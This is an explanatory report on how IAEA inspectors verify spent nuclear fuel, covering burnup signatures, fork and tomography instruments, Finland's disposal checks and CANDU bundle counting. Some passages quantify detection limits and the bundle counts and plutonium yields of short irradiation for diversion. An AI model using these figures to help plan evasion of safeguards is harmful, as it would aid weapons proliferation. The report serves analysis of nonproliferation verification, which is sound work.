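Caesium-137 is the most widely accepted indicator of burnup. Six to seven percent of fissions produce it, whether in uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and it hardly absorbs neutrons, so the amount grows almost in proportion to burnup. An assembly that left the core at 10 GWd/t contains less than a quarter as much caesium-137 as one that reached 45 GWd/t.

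Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so its signal falls by only about 2% a year, and a one-year error in the cooling time changes the calculated burnup by about 2%. The fuel's enrichment has little effect on the result. It changes the share of fissions that occur in plutonium instead of uranium, but both produce nearly the same amount of caesium-137 per fission.

The main difficulty in measuring burnup from gamma rays is that the fuel absorbs many of them. A rod 1 cm thick absorbs 39% of the gamma rays from its caesium-137, and about 92% of the signal from a pressurized-water reactor assembly comes from its three outer rows. Phillips puts the accuracy of burnup measurements at 1 to 4% for single rods. For 14 whole assemblies with burnups of 16 to 33 GWd/t, the measurements scattered by just under 5% around the line relating them to declared burnup.

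Another isotope, caesium-134, takes two neutrons to make. One splits a nucleus, which leads to stable caesium-133, and a second turns the caesium-133 into caesium-134. Its amount therefore grows roughly with the square of burnup, much as plutonium-240 does early on, and the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 grows roughly in proportion to burnup. The ratio is easier to measure in a pond than an absolute amount, because inspectors don't need to know exactly what fraction of the gamma rays reaches the detector. For the same 14 assemblies, the ratio was about as accurate as caesium-137 alone.

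Caesium-134 has a half-life of about two years, so the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 falls by 27% in a year. Inspectors therefore need to know how long the fuel has been cooling to estimate its burnup accurately. For older fuel, they can use europium-154, which has a half-life of 8.5 years. The caesium ratio also depends on enrichment. Less enriched fuel, such as CANDU fuel, needs more neutrons to produce the same energy, so it has a higher ratio at the same burnup.

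### Neutrons from curium

Most of the neutrons from spent fuel come from curium-244, which forms after uranium-238 has captured six neutrons in succession. A year after discharge, fuel with a burnup of 33 GWd/t contains only about 18 grams of curium-244 per tonne. According to Phillips's figures, those 18 grams emit about three quarters of the neutrons, while all the plutonium emits about 2%.

Because curium takes so many captures to make, the signal rises much faster than burnup. Above about 10 GWd/t it follows a power law:

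neutron rate ≈ a × burnup^β, with β usually between 3 and 4

Here a is a constant found by calibration. Doubling the burnup multiplies the neutrons by 8 to 16, and an assembly with 10% less burnup than declared would emit roughly 30% fewer neutrons than expected. Because the neutron count rises so steeply with burnup, a 10% error in the count becomes an error of only about 3% in the burnup. Neutrons escape from the middle of an assembly almost as easily as from the edge, but 10 cm of water cuts their number tenfold, so the detector has to be right beside the fuel.

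Recently discharged fuel also contains curium-242, which has a half-life of about five months and can add a large and variable share of the neutrons. Most of it decays within about two years, and the neutron signal then declines with the 18-year half-life of curium-244. In one trial on 36 boiling-water assemblies, one assembly was an outlier because it had spent three years in the pond before going back into the reactor, where it produced an unusual amount of curium-242. After a correction for cooling time, its result agreed with the others.

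Initial enrichment has a large effect on neutron emission. Among 17 pressurized-water assemblies, the four that started with 2.4% uranium-235 emitted significantly more neutrons than assemblies of the same burnup and cooling time that started with 3.6%. An inspector who ignored enrichment would have overestimated the burnup of those four. For the assemblies that started with 3.6%, the burnup calculated from neutrons differed from the declared value by only 0.9% on average.

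### Cherenkov light

Gamma rays from spent fuel knock electrons loose, and electrons that move through the water faster than light travels in water emit a blue glow called Cherenkov light. A gamma ray with an energy of 2 MeV (million electronvolts) produces about 500 times as much of this light as one of 0.6 MeV. The 0.66 MeV rays of caesium-137 therefore contribute little, and in recently discharged fuel most of the light comes from fission products that decay within a few years. The glow is brighter at higher burnup, but it fades quickly and also depends on the reactor's power shortly before discharge. Enrichment affects the glow only slightly, by changing the mixture of fission products.

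Inspectors view the Cherenkov glow from above the pond through a modified night-vision device, without putting anything in the water or moving the fuel. The gaps between the rods channel light upward from the whole length of the assembly. The operator has to turn off most of the lights. The digital Cherenkov viewing device replaces the inspector's eye with a sensitive camera and records each assembly's brightness, which inspectors can compare with the brightness expected from the declared burnup and cooling time. This check is coarse, since its usual benchmark is an assembly with half its rods replaced.

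The signals differ greatly in how long they last:

| Signal | Growth with burnup | Left after 5 years | Left after 20 years | Effect of higher enrichment at equal burnup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 gamma rays | roughly proportional | 89% | 63% | almost none |
| Caesium-134 to caesium-137 ratio | roughly proportional | 21% | 0.2% | lower |
| Curium-244 neutrons | third to fourth power | 83% | 46% | much lower |
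| Cherenkov light | brighter, but depends on recent power | much dimmer | faint | slight |

### The fork detector

The fork detector measures both gamma rays and neutrons. Its two arms fit around opposite sides of an assembly, and each contains one chamber that measures total gamma radiation and others that count neutrons. The operator's crane lifts the assembly partway out of its rack, and inspectors usually measure it only at mid-height. According to Phillips, each assembly takes five to seven minutes, and the burnup measurement is accurate to about 5%.

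Inspectors use the gamma reading mainly to check the cooling time, which they need to interpret the neutron reading. Once fuel has cooled for a year, its total gamma radiation is roughly proportional to burnup. If inspectors divide each assembly's gamma reading by its declared burnup, the results for many assemblies fall along a smooth curve when plotted against cooling time. If an assembly is well off the curve, its recorded burnup or discharge date is probably wrong.

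More recently, inspectors have begun to compare fork readings with predictions from ORIGEN, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory computer code that calculates the fuel's composition from the operator's account of its history. Vaccaro, Gauld and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing the Fork detector for quantitative spent nuclear fuel verification*, tested the method on 339 assemblies during routine cask loading in Europe and on 50 more in Sweden. The IAEA has since applied it to a large set of pressurized-water fuel, including the VVER-1000 type that Bushehr uses. The differences between measurement and prediction had a standard deviation of 8% for neutrons and 6% for gamma rays, according to Rapisarda (2023), in *Advanced Analysis of the IAEA Fork Detector Data for Partial Defect Verification*. For 13 assemblies of the smaller VVER-440 type at Loviisa in Finland, *Validation of ORIGEN for VVER-440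 spent fuel* reports agreement generally within 12%, with one exception.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many rods must be missing for a fork to detect the loss. If the neutron signal is proportional to the mass of fuel, as Rapisarda assumes, nearly a quarter of the rods would have to be missing, because a reliable alarm needs a drop of 2.93 standard deviations, or about 23%, under the thresholds used earlier for a plutonium balance. Trials provide limited evidence on this. Among the 36 boiling-water assemblies, three with several missing rods gave low neutron counts, but workers had also rebuilt them from rods of differing burnup, which accounted for part of the shortfall. The IAEA is seeking authorization to use the fork to look for missing rods in pressurized-water fuel.

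### Gamma tomography

Passive gamma emission tomography produces an image of the individual rods, much as a hospital scan images a patient who has received a radioactive tracer. The operator places the assembly in the central hole of a ring-shaped underwater instrument. Two banks of small detectors inside the ring rotate around the fuel, each behind a narrow slit that admits gamma rays from only one direction. A full turn takes just under five minutes and consists of 360 readings of about 0.8 seconds each. A computer then finds the cross-section that best fits the readings and classifies each rod position as filled or empty by comparing it with its neighbours.

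The IAEA approved the passive gamma emission tomography (PGET) instrument for inspections in 2017. Virta, Backholm and colleagues (2020) write in *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)* that a fork detector can detect only gross deviations, while tomography can detect a single missing rod. They measured 78 assemblies at Finland's two nuclear power plants. Eight of these had one to three missing rods, and the software found all of them. The smallest loss was one of the 126 rods normally in a VVER-440 assembly, less than 1% of its fuel.

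In another assembly, the software classified two rods as missing. They were in place but had spent only two of the usual four fuel cycles in the core. The error would still be useful to an inspector, because the burnup of those rods differed from that of the other rods.

Results depend on fuel type. *Improved Passive Gamma Emission Tomography image quality in the central region* (Virta, Bubba and colleagues, 2022) gives separate figures for the two plants. Most of the empty positions in these tests were water channels built into the assemblies, since few assemblies had missing rods.

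| Plant and fuel | Empty positions classified correctly | Filled positions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto, boiling-water fuel (2021) | 100% | 99.2% |
| Loviisa, VVER-440 fuel (2020 and 2021) | 88.0% | 99.9% |

The 88% figure was a large improvement on the 35% of earlier work. Much of the improvement came from better use of the angles at which the detectors have a clear line between the rows of rods. Loviisa's fuel is difficult because its only water channel is in the centre of a dense hexagonal grid. Caesium-137 gamma rays from there have to pass through at least three rods, and only about 2.5% do. Gamma rays from europium-154 have nearly twice the energy, and about 20% get through, but they are so rare that a comparable scan could take more than ten times as long.

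Software that correctly identifies 99.2% of filled positions would still wrongly report an average of 0.7 missing rods per modern boiling-water assembly, which has about 90 rods. Most of the errors occurred at the same few positions in particular types of assembly, possibly where rods contain a neutron absorber, so inspectors can learn to expect them.

Replaced rods are harder to find than missing ones, especially if the substitutes resemble spent fuel. Virta, Backholm and their co-authors therefore want the software to include a third category, "abnormal", for rods that need closer inspection before the assembly can be sent for disposal.

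### Finland: one chance to measure

Finland intends to bury all its spent fuel in copper canisters about 430 metres down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. Once the fuel is buried, inspectors can no longer remeasure it as they could in a storage pond, unless antineutrino detectors become far more sensitive.

The repository is close to opening but has not yet received any spent fuel. In October 2026 the government granted an operating licence to Posiva, the company the two plant owners set up to run it. No other spent-fuel repository has an operating licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Two months earlier, Posiva had drilled the first hole meant for a canister of real fuel, to a depth of 8.4 metres, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling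 disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026). STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, still has to inspect the facility before Posiva may begin, and the company has given no start date.

Inspectors will measure every assembly in the storage pond before it goes to the plant that seals it in a canister. Tupasela, Honkamaa and colleagues (2023) explain in *NDA Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal* that the IAEA, the European Commission's inspectorate and STUK will share one set of instruments and the results. The instruments are a tomography ring and a neutron instrument, mounted one above the other, which measure the assembly at the same time.

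The neutron instrument tests for fissile material, which tomography cannot do. Water and plastic around the assembly slow down escaping neutrons and reflect some back into the fuel, where they cause more fissions. Inspectors count the neutrons, slide a cadmium sheet around the fuel to absorb the returning ones, and count again. If the fuel contains fissile material, the count drops. The ratio of the first count to the second would be 0.97 if returning neutrons caused no fissions. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) reports ratios of 1.03 to 1.05 for the vast majority of assemblies. The range is narrow because operators use up their fuel as fully as they safely can, whatever its initial enrichment. Fuel discharged early should therefore have a higher ratio. In the slides for a talk on the same work, Rimppi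 notes that it is easy to tell whether fissile material is present and harder to tell how much.

Between 2017 and 2025, the Finnish teams measured 155 assemblies at the two plants, working in seven of those years at Olkiluoto and five at Loviisa. Burnups ranged from 5.7 to 56 GWd/t and cooling times from 1.9 to 42 years. Fuel will have cooled for at least 20 years before disposal. By then almost all the caesium-134 will have decayed, so most of the image will have to come from caesium-137.

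In routine operation, Posiva plans to bury up to 60 canisters a year, each holding up to 12 assemblies, so inspectors may have to clear 720 assemblies annually. At five minutes each, the scans would take only 60 hours. But at the error rate measured at Olkiluoto in 2021, the software would also wrongly report about 500 rods a year as missing. Unless inspectors can explain these errors quickly, they will either delay disposal or get used to dismissing alarms.

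After the measurement, inspectors again depend on continuity of knowledge until the fuel is underground. If that continuity is lost during transport, they can repeat the tomography in air at the encapsulation plant, using a fork detector in place of the other neutron instrument. They may measure Loviisa's fuel there even if continuity is maintained, because it has much farther to travel.

### Consistency with the declaration

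A fork detector gives one neutron reading and one gamma reading, which are not enough to determine burnup, cooling time and enrichment, all of which affect them. Inspectors therefore use the operator's declared values to predict the readings and check whether they match the measured ones. A match shows that the declaration could be true, but it doesn't rule out other histories that would produce the same readings. According to Phillips, the declared burnup is accurate only to about 5%.

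Such a check can still reveal a large false declaration. If an operator declared 45 GWd/t for fuel that had reached only 10, the caesium-137 signal would be less than a quarter of the expected value and the neutron signal about a hundredth or less. Phillips also points out that it is very difficult to remove plutonium from an assembly without removing the fission products that emit the radiation. The calculated amount of plutonium is less certain. Phillips considers the computer codes accurate to within 5 to 10%, and the error grows by another 5 to 15% if inspectors don't know the reactor's operating history. For an assembly with 5 kg of plutonium, the codes' error alone is 250 to 500 grams.

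Few inspections measure burnup. Bernstein and colleagues list gamma, neutron and Cherenkov measurements as options for spent fuel and say that Cherenkov imaging is the most common. Where fuel is too old or too lightly irradiated to glow clearly, inspectors look for the caesium-137 gamma ray instead, according to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009). A simple check for light or caesium can confirm that an item is irradiated fuel, but it does not distinguish a burnup of 10 GWd/t from one of 45 GWd/t. To detect that difference, inspectors would have to use a fork detector or notice that the reactor had shut down too early.

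## CANDU: tracking fuel in a reactor that refuels while running

Unlike Bushehr, a CANDU reactor refuels at full power. Its operator can remove fuel after six weeks or after ten months without changing the electricity supply, so an outside observer can't detect the removal by watching the grid. Inspectors have to track the fuel itself almost every day of the year, and the IAEA does this mostly with instruments it leaves in the building.

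The Government of Canada (2026) counts 26 CANDU reactors in six countries. Seventeen are in Ontario and New Brunswick, and the other nine are in South Korea, China, Romania, Argentina and India.

### Refuelling at full power

A CANDU has several hundred horizontal pressure tubes instead of one large pressure vessel. The tubes run from one face of the reactor to the other through a tank of heavy water. The 600 MW model, the CANDU-6, has 380 tubes, each holding twelve fuel bundles end to end, for a total of 4,560 bundles. Each bundle is a cylinder about 50 cm long and 10 cm across, made up of short rods that together contain about 19 kg of natural uranium.

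To refuel a tube, the operators send a remotely controlled fuelling machine to each end. The machines lock on and remove the plugs. One then pushes fresh bundles in, while the other receives the irradiated bundles. In a CANDU-6, operators usually replace eight of a tube's twelve bundles at a time. The reactor usually needs 14 or 15 fresh bundles a day, so the machines refuel about two tubes daily.

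CANDU reactors refuel while running because their natural uranium fuel runs down too quickly for the operator to load a year's supply in advance, and shutting down for each fuel change would be uneconomic.

On 1 May 2025, a CANDU-6 at Qinshan in China went offline after running continuously for 738 days, a record for the model, according to Conexus Nuclear's *May 2025 Collaboration Update* (2025). If it ran near full power, it discharged about 10,700 bundles, or more than two cores' worth of fuel.

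A seal would be useless on a reactor that refuels while running. The IAEA noted in 1985 that the core of such a reactor is practically inaccessible, so inspectors cannot count the fuel in it, whereas at Bushehr they do so each time the vessel is open. At a CANDU, they instead count the fresh bundles going in and the irradiated bundles coming out, and assume that the core holds the difference. That assumption is valid only while the operating records and surveillance equipment show nothing unusual.

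CANDU bundles are also harder to track because they are small. A light-water assembly is about four metres long, while a CANDU bundle is no longer than a person's arm. Moving an irradiated bundle safely requires heavy shielding, but it could still leave the building by more routes than an assembly could. The IAEA therefore concentrates on irradiated fuel and tries to watch every opening it could pass through.

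### From the fresh-fuel store to the concrete silo

Point Lepreau, a CANDU-6 in New Brunswick, is an example of how these measures work together. Hadfield, Cameron and Corcoran (2000) described its safeguards arrangements in *IAEA Safeguards*. Hadfield was the station's safeguards officer, and the other two worked for the Canadian regulator.

Fresh bundles arrive in boxes and go into storage. Every July, inspectors count the boxes and bundles and measure a few bundles to check that they contain the declared uranium. They do this at all Canadian nuclear facilities at once, so no site can cover a shortage with bundles borrowed from another. Stations with several reactors may also have counters on the fresh fuel going in. Fresh fuel gets less attention than spent fuel because it is much further from being weapon material. A significant quantity of natural uranium, the amount that contains 75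 kg of uranium-235, is about 550 bundles, and a state would still have to enrich or irradiate it.

Fresh bundles enter the fuelling machine through a port. Irradiated fuel should not be at this port or at various smaller ports in the reactor building, so the IAEA fits them with yes/no monitors. At Point Lepreau, the monitors are small crystals that store energy when radiation hits them and release it as light when heated. An inspector collects the crystals and reads them. They show whether something strongly radioactive has been near the port since the last visit, but they don't record a count or a time.

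Spent bundles come out of the core into the second fuelling machine. The room around the reactor, called the vault, is far too radioactive for people to enter while the reactor is running. The IAEA wants a core discharge monitor there, a set of radiation detectors that records each discharge as it happens. Television cameras elsewhere in the building cover the vault doors and airlocks.

The fuelling machine then carries the bundles to the discharge port, which leads to the pond, and each bundle passes a spent fuel bundle counter there. Allen and Stirling (1979), in *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter*, described an early version with four Geiger counters along the route and a microprocessor that interpreted their signals. The order in which the Geiger counters respond can show which way a bundle is moving. The direction matters because operators sometimes send bundles back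 from the pond to the reactor, and the IAEA wants those counted too. By 1987 most CANDU reactors had a bundle counter, according to *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection of irradiated fuel transfer*. The bundle counter also checks that what passes is radioactive enough to be spent fuel.

Cameras monitor the bundles in the pond, and inspectors view them through an underwater television camera during the July check. Where the operator stores bundles in large stacks or baskets, inspectors can seal the whole stack and later check one seal instead of hundreds of bundles.

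After some years the operator moves the fuel into dry storage. At Point Lepreau, workers load it into baskets and drive it about a mile to a row of concrete silos. Bundles are hard to re-examine inside a closed silo, so the IAEA puts two seals on each silo and doesn't keep a camera on it.

For years, the system at Point Lepreau had no working monitor at the reactor itself. The original plan put radiation-hardened cameras in the vault, one aimed at each face of the reactor, but they failed early. In 2000 the station still had no core discharge monitor, though Hadfield and colleagues expected one. Without it, the figure for the fuel in the core depended on the operator's records and the bundle counter at the pond.

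A bundle counter records only the fuel that reaches it, so if a bundle left the fuelling machine somewhere else, inspectors would depend on the yes/no monitors and the cameras at the doors. A monitor at the reactor face closes this gap by independently counting bundles as they leave the core. If it records 40 bundles leaving and the counter records 38 arriving, inspectors need an explanation for the other two.

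### The core discharge monitor

Counting fuel bundles in the vault is difficult because the monitor has to distinguish bundles that have just left the core from other sources of radiation. The reactor emits radiation all the time, old contamination adds more, and a fuelling machine full of spent fuel gives off a strong signal wherever it goes.

*Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* (1990) reports tests that staff from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the IAEA ran in the summer of 1987 at Bruce A, a four-reactor CANDU station on Lake Huron. Their main detector contained beryllium. A gamma ray above about 1.6 MeV can knock a neutron out of a beryllium nucleus, and a small fission chamber beside the beryllium counted these neutrons. A second version used deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in heavy water, and had a threshold of 2.2 MeV.

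The energy threshold for releasing neutrons from beryllium helps distinguish recently discharged fuel from lingering contamination. The usual contaminants, caesium-137 and cobalt-60, emit their main gamma rays at 0.66 MeV and at up to 1.33 MeV, which is below the threshold. Fuel that was undergoing fission a few minutes earlier contains many short-lived fission products that emit higher-energy gamma rays. Fission chambers also keep working in gamma fields that would overwhelm most other detectors.

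The team mounted the detectors on the trolley that carries the fuelling machine beneath the reactors, with the electronics inside a lead shield weighing nearly 1.4 tonnes. The equipment took a reading about every ten seconds and ran unattended for five weeks. Nobody had been able to tell the team how much radiation to expect, and the team admits it was lucky with the sensitivity of the detectors.

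At Bruce, the machines push bundles out in pairs. One recorded refuelling run took about four hours in the vault, with eight pushes removing 16 bundles from three tubes. Each push produced a sharp peak three to nine times as high as the surrounding signal. Some peaks have a small bump on the rising edge, where the machine pulled the bundles back slightly and pushed again to make sure they were secure.

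Between the peaks, the signal rose and fell as the machine turned its magazine, replaced the plugs and moved on to the next tube. When the machine stood still, the signal decayed smoothly, and the team separated the decay into components with half-lives of 52 seconds, 16 minutes and 75 minutes. Caesium-137 and cobalt-60 have half-lives measured in years, so their radiation would have stayed level all afternoon. The decay was therefore good evidence that the detectors were responding to freshly discharged fuel.

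A very large rise about five hours into the record puzzled the team at first. The station's fuel handlers recognised it as the machine descending onto the trolley, which brought the fuel within three metres of the detectors. The team could then follow the same fuel to the storage area and identify the pushes into the discharge port.

A second type of detector, the ionization chamber, measured total gamma radiation. An unshielded chamber recorded both the machine's movements and peaks for the pushes, while a shielded one recorded only the movements. Somebody trying to imitate a normal refuelling, or hide an abnormal one, would have to get several such traces right at once, which the paper gives as an important reason for using more than one type of detector.

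In the trial, the detectors registered many, but not all, of the pushes at the opposite face of the reactor, and those signals barely exceeded the background. A reliable system therefore needs detectors on both sides. The team could not prove that the counts came only from gamma rays hitting beryllium, since stray neutrons in the vault may have contributed. This hardly matters for counting fuel, because the peaks came from fuel leaving the core either way.

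A more important limit is that the monitor counts pushes but doesn't measure burnup. The height of a peak depends on how far away the tube is and how strong the neutron flux was where the bundles had been. In the first tube, the second pair gave a higher peak than the first only because it came from nearer the centre of the core. To find out whether fuel is leaving early, inspectors have to compare the times and numbers of pushes with the reactor's power and the operator's record of which tube received fresh fuel and when.

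### How many bundles hold 8 kg of plutonium

The IAEA reckons that about 150 irradiated bundles contain one significant quantity. That comes to:

8,000 g ÷ 150 bundles ≈ 53 g of plutonium per bundle

This is a cautious planning figure, not a measurement. Fuel that has reached the full burnup of 7,500 MWd/t contains closer to 70 g of plutonium per bundle, so about 115 bundles would be enough. Either way, a diverter would need far more items than the two assemblies that suffice at a large light-water reactor.

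But a CANDU-6 normally discharges 150 bundles in only about ten days, or around 35 such batches a year. The Bruce paper says a CANDU might discharge 55 to 65 bundles a week, at which rate 150 would take about two and a half weeks. That rate is hard to reconcile with a large reactor running steadily at full power and normal burnup, which would discharge about 100 bundles a week or more.

Now suppose that the operator wants weapons-grade plutonium and removes the fuel at 1,000 MWd/t. Natural uranium in a heavy-water reactor at first produces about 0.9 g of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. A tonne of fuel would then contain 0.9 kg, and a bundle about 17 g:

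8,000 g ÷ 17 g ≈ 470 bundles

The number of bundles rises by less than the burnup falls because fuel that stays in the reactor longer burns much of the plutonium it produces.

| CANDU-6 at full power | Normal discharge | Short irradiation |
|---|---|---|
| Burnup (MWd/t) | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Full-power days in the core | about 310 | about 42 |
| Plutonium per bundle | 53 to 70 g | about 17 g |
| Bundles containing 8 kg of plutonium | 115 to 150 | about 470 |
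| Bundles used per day if all fuel is treated this way | 14 or 15 | about 108 |

An operator who treated the whole core like this would need more than seven times the usual supply of fresh fuel, about 750 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 100. The fuelling machines would probably not keep up. At the pace of the recorded run at Bruce, where 16 bundles took four hours, the 108 bundles needed each day would take 27 hours in the vault.

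A smaller effort would be much less noticeable in the station's fuel consumption. If the operator irradiated only 470 bundles a year briefly and everything else normally, the station would need about 410 bundles more than its usual 5,300 or so. An auditor comparing fuel use with electricity output might attribute that 8% increase to a poor year. Counting bundles leaves no such margin, because all 470 have to leave the core past any monitors there, and must then either be in the pond or be missing from it. Inspectors at a CANDU therefore rely on counting each discharge and use fuel consumption as a check.

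### What it costs to watch a CANDU

In 1985 the IAEA expected to spend 40 to 50 person-days a year inspecting a 600 MW CANDU reactor, about three times as much as on a light-water reactor. Fifty person-days was also the most it could normally spend at such a plant.

The routine at Point Lepreau in 2000 explains some of the difference. Every three months, inspectors compared the station's books with the government's reports to the IAEA, checked the bundle counter against the loading records, serviced the cameras and counters, and confirmed that the reactor was running. The July check took two IAEA inspectors and a Canadian officer three or four days, and station staff spent as much time on it. Transfers to dry storage also needed attention.

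The pond gets harder to check each year. After ten years of operation it may contain 50,000 bundles, stacked several layers deep. *Verification of CANDU-Type Spent Fuel Bundles Without Fuel Movement* (Arlt, Madueme and colleagues, 1988) called moving the fuel for inspection "an extreme burden" for both the IAEA and the state, and proposed ways of checking bundles where they lie. *Instrument Development for Safeguards Implementation on Spent CANDU Fuels in Korea* (Lee, Cha and colleagues) describes three instruments that South Korea later developed for its own national inspections. One verifies bundles in the pond, another reads their serial numbers under water, and the third takes a radiation "fingerprint" of fuel in dry storage.

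Stirling, Allen and Shorey found in *Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program* that the design of the fuel-handling equipment strongly affects how much safeguards cost and how well they work. A station where all spent fuel has to pass through one narrow port needs fewer cameras than one with several exits.

Whitlock and Trask (2011) report in *Operational Transparency* that the IAEA considers CANDU reactors sufficiently safeguarded, though at greater expense than other designs. They also report that remote monitoring and less frequent visits have brought large savings. Inspectors can make fewer but random visits in countries such as Canada, where the IAEA has wider rights of access and has concluded that there is no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

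### The argument over CANDU and proliferation

Whitlock and Trask worked for Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that developed the CANDU. They say that CANDU reactors tend to have more advanced and comprehensive safeguards than other commercial designs. They point out that the IAEA relies on outsiders noticing a shutdown at a pressurized-water reactor, whereas at a CANDU the IAEA's own instruments count the bundles leaving the core and entering the pond.

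Defenders also point to features of the reactor. The plutonium is spread thinly over many bundles. The automatic fuelling machines leave a digital record of where and when each fuel change took place. And a country that burns natural uranium doesn't need an enrichment plant, which could produce bomb material without a reactor.

Richard Leaver, an Australian political scientist, accepts this last advantage in theory but thinks that using natural uranium raises the risk of proliferation. Such a reactor gives a state a cheap short cut to plutonium, he argues in *Nuclear Safeguards* (2009), and nearly every country known to have tested a nuclear weapon got its first plutonium from a natural-uranium reactor of some kind. Most of those reactors, though, were built for weapons or research rather than electricity.

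Leaver also stresses that fuel can enter and leave a CANDU with no sign visible from outside, so he says inspectors have to visit about once every nine days. The IAEA would visit roughly that often if it spread 40 person-days evenly over a year. In practice, inspectors visited Point Lepreau far less often, stayed longer, and relied on instruments for daily monitoring.

Canada's export history is the critics' other main argument. The Tyee's *Canada Calls Reactors Peaceful Not So Simple* (2025) recalls that Canada gave India the CIRUS reactor in 1956 and that India used it to produce the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. CIRUS was a research reactor, not a CANDU, and Canada supplied it on a written promise of peaceful use before the IAEA existed. The episode is a strong argument against relying on promises, but it gives little evidence of how well counters and cameras safeguard a power station.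 It is still relevant because CIRUS also used natural uranium and heavy water, and India later built its own power reactors on the CANDU pattern.

M. V. Ramana of the University of British Columbia makes the much broader claim that nuclear energy as such "cannot be separated from nuclear weapons" (*Nuclear Ambitions, Nuclear Consequences*, UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs). If he is right, the objection applies to light-water reactors such as Bushehr as much as to CANDU reactors such as those at Bruce, and it gives a buyer no reason to prefer one type of reactor to another.

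The designers have the better case when the IAEA's equipment is working and inspectors can get in, because every discharge then leaves a record that the operator doesn't control. Leaver's point matters more if the state stops cooperating. The operator of a light-water reactor would still have to shut it down to remove fuel, but the operator of a CANDU could switch to short irradiation while the station went on supplying power. The instruments also don't help where the IAEA doesn't use them. According to Leaver, it was understood that the IAEA wouldn't use them at China's two CANDUs when China put those reactors on the list of plants open to inspection.

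### Streaming the operating data

Whitlock and Trask proposed going beyond bundle counting with "operational transparency", in which the IAEA would receive the same signals as the operator in real time or close to it. A CANDU's control computers continuously receive hundreds of signals, including the neutron flux at many points in the core, temperatures, pressures, and the positions of the control devices and fuelling machines. The IAEA may ask for such data, but in practice does so only when something already looks wrong.

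IAEA software, at the plant or at headquarters in Vienna, would look for departures from routine and reduce the data to fewer than ten indicators, any one of which could prompt a closer look.

The main example uses the neutron flux in the core to check the refuelling records. As fuel burns up, the flux around it changes, and operators use a map of the flux to decide which tubes to refuel next. The IAEA's software could make the same calculation and compare the expected refuelling with what the fuelling machines and core discharge monitors recorded. It would flag any tubes that were refuelled unnecessarily or visited far too often. The comparison might also help to detect misuse, because undeclared uranium in a tube would absorb neutrons and disturb the flux around it.

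The weakness is that the flux detectors belong to the operator, unlike a core discharge monitor, which belongs to the IAEA. The signals would therefore come from the country that the IAEA is checking. Whitlock and Trask call strong cyber security a critical part of the idea and offer two answers. Hundreds of signals from one reactor depend on each other in complicated ways, so false data would be difficult to keep consistent. Engineers could also mark each signal at its source with a changing signature, to show that it came from that detector at that moment and was not a recording.

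The signature seems more convincing than consistency, which is good protection against a clumsy forger but weaker against people who know the plant as well as its operators do. The proposal would probably work best as an addition to the IAEA's own monitors, so that inspectors could check each set of data against the other.

Whitlock and Trask also had later reactors in mind. In a pebble-bed reactor, thousands of fuel balls circulate through the core, and in a molten-salt reactor the fuel is a liquid, so inspectors have no bundles to count. The IAEA was already considering antineutrino detectors for such plants. A CANDU, with its small fuel bundles and daily refuelling, would make a good test site for methods that follow trends instead of individual items.

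### Monitors, seals and paperwork in 2025

Recent documents from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the national regulator, describe a more traditional system of core discharge monitors, seals and unannounced inspections. They also record the small failures that such a system has to tolerate.

In 2024, some unannounced IAEA inspections at the Pickering station, near Toronto, had unsatisfactory results. The neighbouring waste facility, which stores Pickering's spent fuel, had caused this by supplying operational information late or incorrectly, according to CNSC's *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024*. Inspectors who arrive without warning need an up-to-date account of where the fuel should be, and without one the inspection can fail even if every bundle is in place. That December, the operator also reported an accidentally broken seal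 on IAEA equipment. The regulator still rated the facility's safeguards as satisfactory.

Bruce A, where the 1987 trial took place, now has its own core discharge monitors. On 30 September 2025, an electrical fault at Unit 3 disturbed the power supply across the station and affected the lighting and the IAEA's monitors at Units 2 and 3, according to the minutes of the CNSC's October meeting (CNSC, 2025). The power supply was fully back within two hours. Unit 2 was offline for maintenance at the time and Unit 3 was in the middle of a long rebuild, so neither was refuelling at power.

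The electronics in the 1987 trial had batteries that could last more than 24 hours, so a power cut need not stop a monitor of this kind from recording. Even if the monitor recorded nothing for two hours, a running reactor could have discharged only about eight bundles at the pace of the recorded run. Those bundles would contain about 0.4 kg of plutonium at the IAEA's planning figure, a twentieth of a significant quantity.

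## Pakistan, India and China: power reactors with failed or absent inspection

Inspectors at Bushehr or Point Lepreau start from a list of all the fuel and have the right to check it. In Pakistan in 1981, inspectors had the same right but could no longer be sure the list was complete. The IAEA has no routine access to eight of India's heavy-water power reactors or to China's two new breeder reactors, so outsiders have to rely on electricity figures, uranium supply and satellite images.

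### Karachi, 1981

The Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP) was a small Canadian-built heavy-water reactor that produced 137 MW of electricity. It began operating in 1972 and, like the larger CANDUs, refuelled while running. Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so safeguards covered the reactor but not all of the country's other nuclear facilities.

Ruby (1981), in *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits*, reports that IAEA officials had just sent their Board of Governors an unusual warning that the agency might soon be unable to account for all of Pakistan's nuclear material, because the country could now make its own reactor fuel. In its report on the previous year, the IAEA had given its usual assurance that it had found no diversion of a significant amount of material.

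The warning included no report of missing fuel. As long as KANUPP's fuel came from Canada, inspectors knew from the supplier's records how many bundles had entered the country. Canada cut off supplies in 1976, and Pakistan then built a fuel plant that was not under safeguards, so only Pakistan knew how many bundles it made. The operator could therefore have irradiated undeclared bundles without changing the count of declared ones. To rule this out, inspectors had to monitor the reactor itself, but KANUPP had too few instruments for that. The bundle counters that CANDU stations later relied on were still new.

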